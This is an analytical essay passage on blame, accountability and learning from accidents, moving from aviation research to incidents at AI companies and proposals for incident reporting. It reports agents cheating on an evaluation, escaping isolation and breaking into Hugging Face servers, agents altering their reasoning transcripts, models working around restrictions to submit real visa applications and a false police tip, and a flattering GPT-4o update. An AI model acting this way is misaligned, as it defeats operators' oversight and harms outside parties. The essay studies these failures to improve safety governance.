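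Accountability can interfere with learning from errors as well as reporting them. In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, published in 2000, Morris and Moore analysed reports that experienced pilots had filed after dangerous incidents. They also put college students in a flight simulator under different conditions of accountability. People learned more when they thought about how they could have acted better, and accountability to superiors inhibited this kind of thinking. Among real pilots, private flyers drew more lessons than airline pilots, who answer to an employer. Airline pilots may have had less left to learn or may have written more guardedly, but the simulator experiments also suggest that accountability to superiors inhibits learning.

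The lesson that helped these pilots was about a local cause, their own action, so focusing on the operator does not always hinder learning. A pilot who thinks "if only I had checked" may fly better next time. But a manager who also attributes the problem to the pilot's failure to check may leave a bad procedure in place.

### What airlines learn

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, tested whether airlines learn more when their errors have varied causes. They sorted the causes of 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997 into 23 categories. They measured variety as −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores about 0.64, while one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores about 1.10.

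Airlines whose past mishaps had more varied causes had lower accident rates afterwards. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that varied causes force airlines to look deeper than blaming the pilot. In an example an airline executive gave them, one of the company's pilots had taken off without de-icing, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace engine covers, which caused both engines to lose oil in flight. The airline connected the two errors only when it looked beyond the individuals and found that everyone was hurrying to get flights out on time.

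The benefit applied mainly to specialist airlines, which have a narrower range of operations. Haunschild and Sullivan had expected this partly because complex organizations are more political, an idea they took from Perrow and Sagan. Their result is consistent with Sagan's argument but doesn't test it. They measured the causes of accidents, not how much anyone blamed a pilot, and complex airlines may also have benefited less because they had too much information to handle.

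In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used data from 1990 to 2007 to compare each airline with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other companies' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses without clear signs of danger. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fire on board and ice on the wings as examples of obvious danger, and an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should be stationary as an example of a near-miss without clear signs of danger. However, Madsen told The Daily Universe, in *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), that airlines pay more attention to near-misses than any other industry does.

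This is some of the best evidence that organizations fail to learn from near-accidents more because they misread them than because people fear blame. If fear were the main obstacle, airlines should learn least from the events most likely to get someone fired, which are often the frightening ones. The comparison is imperfect because an engine fire is also much harder to hide than a slow roll.

### Just culture and accountability

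An organization can do all this and still punish some acts. Reason thought a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable, because acts such as sabotage or flying drunk deserve punishment and employees would not respect an amnesty that covered them. He argued for a just culture instead. British Airways reserved discipline for employees who took risks that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken.

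Critics worry that this lets people off too lightly. Soule, a commentator on high-reliability organizations, argues that holding people accountable for errors and lapses in judgment is essential for improving performance. He also observes that academics who admire these organizations overlook how few people join already in the habit of facing facts about their errors. Defenders reply that a just culture still holds people accountable for recklessness, and that a pilot who explains a mistake in detail is accounting for it. Soule's examples include higher authorities exposing superficial reviews and dismissing toxic leaders. Sagan would have welcomed that kind of accountability because it reaches the people who usually escape it.

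The experiments suggest a stricter version of the policy, in which an organization judges decisions and ignores their outcomes. It would question a reckless decision even if it ended well, and forgive an honest mistake even if it killed people. Dillon and Tinsley's participants instead judged managers by outcomes, and the researchers called the failure to hold managers accountable for near-misses a missed chance to learn.

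A harder problem is deciding who judges whether a pilot was reckless. The British Airways order applied the test of prudence "in the Company's opinion", which leaves that judgement to managers who may have an interest in calling the pilot reckless. A just culture inside one company therefore depends on the restraint of managers, the people Sagan was worried about.

### Investigators with less to lose

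Aviation deals with that problem partly by having independent bodies investigate accidents. Annex 13, an international agreement of 1951, made preventing future accidents the main purpose of an investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the airlines and the FAA, investigates accidents. It cannot prosecute anyone, and courts cannot use its findings as evidence of liability.

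The aviation writer Kyra Dempsey describes in the magazine *Asterisk* what this made possible after a 1991 accident in Los Angeles, in which an airliner landed on top of a commuter plane and 35 people died. The controller, Robin Lee Wascher, had forgotten that the smaller plane was on the runway. She told her supervisor that night and later testified, and nobody punished her. The NTSB found that the ground radar display at her station was out of service, that lights on a new terminal blocked her view, and that the rules allowed controllers to hold planes on a runway at night. Changes to equipment and rules followed.

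Dempsey contrasts this with a 1983 near-accident in Canada, when an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel and glided to a landing on a drag strip. A judge who could recommend prosecution led the inquiry. The captain said he had checked the rules and heard that maintenance had cleared the plane to fly without working fuel gauges, but everyone else present denied it. Dempsey suspects that he had not checked and invented a safer story. If so, the threat of prosecution kept investigators from learning why he made the mistake. Two cases cannot prove the rule, especially when one witness was exceptionally candid.

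Aviation refutes the claim that blame must always prevent learning, but it does not refute Sagan's weaker claim. His nuclear commands investigated themselves, often in secret, whereas an airline faces outside investigators and can learn from its competitors' accidents. It is unclear how much of aviation's safety comes from handling blame well, because much else improved at the same time. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce figures showing that American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in 1957–60 to 7.7 in 1966–70, years before NASA began collecting pilots' reports in 1976.

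Even a good reporting system depends on someone else to act on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, the first fatal crash of a scheduled American passenger airline in more than 15 years. *Near Misses are Crystal Balls*, a blog post by ThinkReliability, a firm that sells methods for investigating accidents, cites years of recorded near-misses around the airport before the collision. Because those records existed, a lack of reporting cannot explain why the warnings failed. The FAA, which controlled the airspace, still had to recognize the pattern and change the routes, and protecting pilots from punishment does not make a regulator do either.

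## What incidents at AI companies show

Accident theory reached AI through research on high-reliability organizations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, listed five of their habits, including studying near misses and letting anyone halt operations. He argued that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales had tried face recognition at 15 public events, where it found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thought staff with time to check each alarm could handle the false ones, but an officer wearing a body camera in a gunfight could not.

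*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a 2022 forum post, asked whether the habits of high-reliability organizations would suit companies that build dangerous models. The writer had doubts, because a reactor crew or a hospital repeats much the same work and soon finds out when it has gone wrong, whereas AI research gives slower and vaguer feedback. The most encouraging evidence came from hospitals that reported cutting serious safety events to zero over nine years. In 2023 the writer treated nine years as a rough minimum for changing a company's culture, but distrusted the graph it came from.

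The 2026 papers focus more on drift. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to the leading AI companies. They find pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, information lost between departments, and weak outside oversight. They concede that "consistency is not proof", because when safety researchers resign or a company rewrites its safety policy, the company may be drifting or may be learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose that a learning company would change its policies when it gets new safety information, while a drifting one would loosen them in response to competitors.

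Barkett and colleagues cite Sagan for the general point that political pressure and bureaucratic interests shape organizations, but they don't take up his argument about blame. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) come closer to it in *Unsafe at any AUC*, though they rely on Perrow, Vaughan and Leveson and don't cite Sagan. They criticize the field's technical fixes for "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers" and consumers. Other papers from 2026 also draw on research related to Sagan's. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Perrow and Vaughan, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* borrows from high-reliability theory, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* cites Reason in calling for near-miss reports and protected ways to raise an alarm.

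### Who the operator is

The front-line operator is usually easy to identify in a cockpit or on a hospital ward. At an AI company, it could be the engineer who edits a model's instructions, the evaluator who runs a test and responds to its alarms, or the user who types a request. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted Nazi references. Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the responsibility on users. His staff blamed an update to the code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

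AI agents add another candidate for blame. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, so the model is the operator when something goes wrong. Its written reasoning is the closest thing investigators have to a witness statement, but they cannot fully rely on it. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI as saying that agents in one incident had tried to modify their reasoning transcripts. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

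Blaming the model can protect leaders in the same way as blaming an operator. A company can retrain the model or restrict access to it without examining its own decisions, and no union or lawyer will contest the finding on the model's behalf. Kroll and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for automated systems they barely control. An AI company could do the reverse and blame an automated system for decisions that people made.

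But a model's behaviour can be the true cause, and an investigation that ignored it would miss that cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it. An AI company also has far more influence over its model than an airline has over its pilots, because it chooses what to reward in training, which tools the model gets and which safeguards are on.

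A finding about the model therefore identifies a local cause only if the inquiry stops there. If investigators also ask why training rewarded the behaviour and who knew about it, they find organizational causes. Training can still produce behaviour that surprises a careful company, and the organizational question is then why the company ran a model it did not understand under those conditions.

### The companies' own accounts

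In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation. It told Grok to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He added that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should", much as Harold Brown had assured President Carter in 1979. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which was a weakness in the company's checks as well as one newcomer's mistake.

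On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI blamed a change by an employee. xAI's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, was vaguer. The company wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made" and that someone had circumvented its review process. It mentioned employees only when it promised to stop them from changing the prompt without review. The phrase "rogue employee" appeared in one of Grok's replies to a user.

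Twice in three months, someone changed the prompt without effective review. Sagan's argument predicts this kind of repetition when leaders blame one person for a failure. The repetition doesn't prove that blame was the reason, since a young company in a hurry might neglect its review process even if nobody had interests to protect. The failure in July came from a code update, so it is less clearly a repeat. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, members of Congress asked xAI what checks it had introduced since May.

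OpenAI's explanation of a failure that same spring is harder to reconcile with Sagan. In late April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the new version within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because the test results looked good and trial users liked it. The company acknowledged that this "was the wrong call."

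That decision was an organizational cause, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged it about a week after the release. But the company wrote as "we", so no particular leader had to answer for the decision. OpenAI also had little to gain from hiding a fault that its users could see.

The most serious case occurred in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. Agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they ran code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to agents trying to cheat on the test, and warned that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

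No human directed the attack, but people had set up the conditions for it. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards in order to measure what the models could do. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI disclosed all this itself, so it did not blame the incident on the models alone.

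The company had also missed several near-accidents. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down a shared server. The security team fixed the local cause, a faulty server, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not realize that agents were communicating with one another.

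OpenAI's account contains no sign that anyone kept quiet for fear of blame. People noticed the problem, but the information either did not reach the right people or did not alarm them. This resembles what happened at the airlines that learned little from near-misses without clear signs of danger, and it fits Barkett and colleagues' point about information lost between departments. But the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff misread the alert or felt pressure to keep the evaluation running.

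OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a research organization, work at its offices for a total of six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, and the warnings of May and June came earlier. The investigators had also set out to understand the agents' behaviour. As a result, outsiders examined the operator, in this case the agents, while OpenAI itself described the decisions of its staff and leaders. A commenter on the forum version of the *Brief independent investigation* called the terms of access extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that the NTSB has to aviation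 accidents.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar experience. According to Gioino, its models broke into three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring used on its public versions, as OpenAI's tests had. Because both competitors made this choice, it looks more like an industry habit than one evaluator's mistake.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a further set of incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website between May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the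 delay.

| Case | Who wrote the account | Cause given | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An xAI co-founder, on X | A new employee who did not ask for approval, and reviewers who missed the change | xAI reversed the change |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI | New training signals, missing tests, and a decision to release the model despite testers' doubts | OpenAI withdrew the update and promised to let behaviour problems block a release |
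| Grok, May 2025 | xAI | An unauthorized change that circumvented review | xAI published its prompts and promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood Research on the agents' behaviour | Agents that cheated, training that reinforced cheating, and reduced safeguards | OpenAI quarantined the main model, began tightening isolation and monitoring, and planned a centralized incident response |
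| Government websites, October 2026 | Anthropic | Models that mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping | Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations |

Only the account of February 2025 singles out a person. Anthropic's title, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, emphasizes the model, but the company's remedy was to change the test environment. Likewise, NORAD's engineers repaired more in 1980 than officials implied when they spoke of a 46-cent chip. It is too early to say whether the remedies of 2026 work. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The same failure may have recurred, OpenAI may have become better at catching it, or both.

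The companies look more candid than one would expect from Sagan's argument, but nearly all of this evidence comes from what they chose to disclose, often after outsiders had noticed something. Users read Grok's prompt, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own agents. A company has less reason to offer a convenient story when the facts are coming out anyway. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it reported the visa applications to the government itself. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other near-accidents there were, or who or what was blamed for them internally.

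### Speaking up

Outsiders find it even harder to see whether employees keep quiet. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

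Each side has a legitimate concern, because a company needs rules about confidential information and an outside evaluator needs employees who will talk to it. But OpenAI judged whether the researchers had acted acceptably while also having an interest in what they told METR. A just culture inside a single company has the same weakness. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because colleagues cannot check the reasons for themselves. Data on internal reports before and after the dismissals would be needed to show whether it did.

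A survey published the same month, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), reports that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Of those who gave reasons, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing their shares in the company. If these answers are representative, they support Sagan better than the hospital studies do, because a company's leaders control its shares and ward managers control nothing comparable.

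The survey is weak evidence, though. Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, ran it, and the headline figure means little unless the sample was sound. The question also combined worries about safety with those about capability and accuracy, so an engineer who let an exaggerated sales claim pass in a meeting would count the same as one who concealed a near-accident.

### Reporting rules

Mandatory reporting would reduce dependence on what companies choose to reveal. In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* used the Hugging Face break-in to show where existing rules fall short. California requires AI developers to report certain incidents, but state officials said this one did not meet the threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

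GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June. It also recommends rules on what data companies must preserve, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, which would address Perrow's concern about organizations that investigate themselves. Finally, it recommends checking whether companies make the repairs they promised, which would address Sagan's concern that the causes remain after the inquiry ends.

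Another recommendation is to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. Hoefer explains that a report on what failed and when engineers knew about it helps prevent the next incident, but also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. American aviation protects the individual pilot. An arrangement that protects only the company would reassure its lawyers but would not help an engineer who is afraid of being fired.

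The federal government acted quickly after Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation.

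These practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. "Operator" means the organization running the agent, which helpfully keeps responsibility with the company. But the guidance also treats the AI system as the source of a control incident, and a company could use that to end its inquiry at the model. The definition would probably leave out the Grok prompt changes and the over-agreeable GPT-4o, since people made the decisive choices in those cases.

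The agencies ask for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes operation. OpenAI's repair of its server in July 2026 would have failed that standard, had it applied then, because evaluations resumed before anyone understood what the agents had been doing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) emphasizes that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning. Methods for analysing AI incidents are still at an early stage. The federal practices are also voluntary and leave the root-cause analysis to the company whose decisions may have caused the incident.
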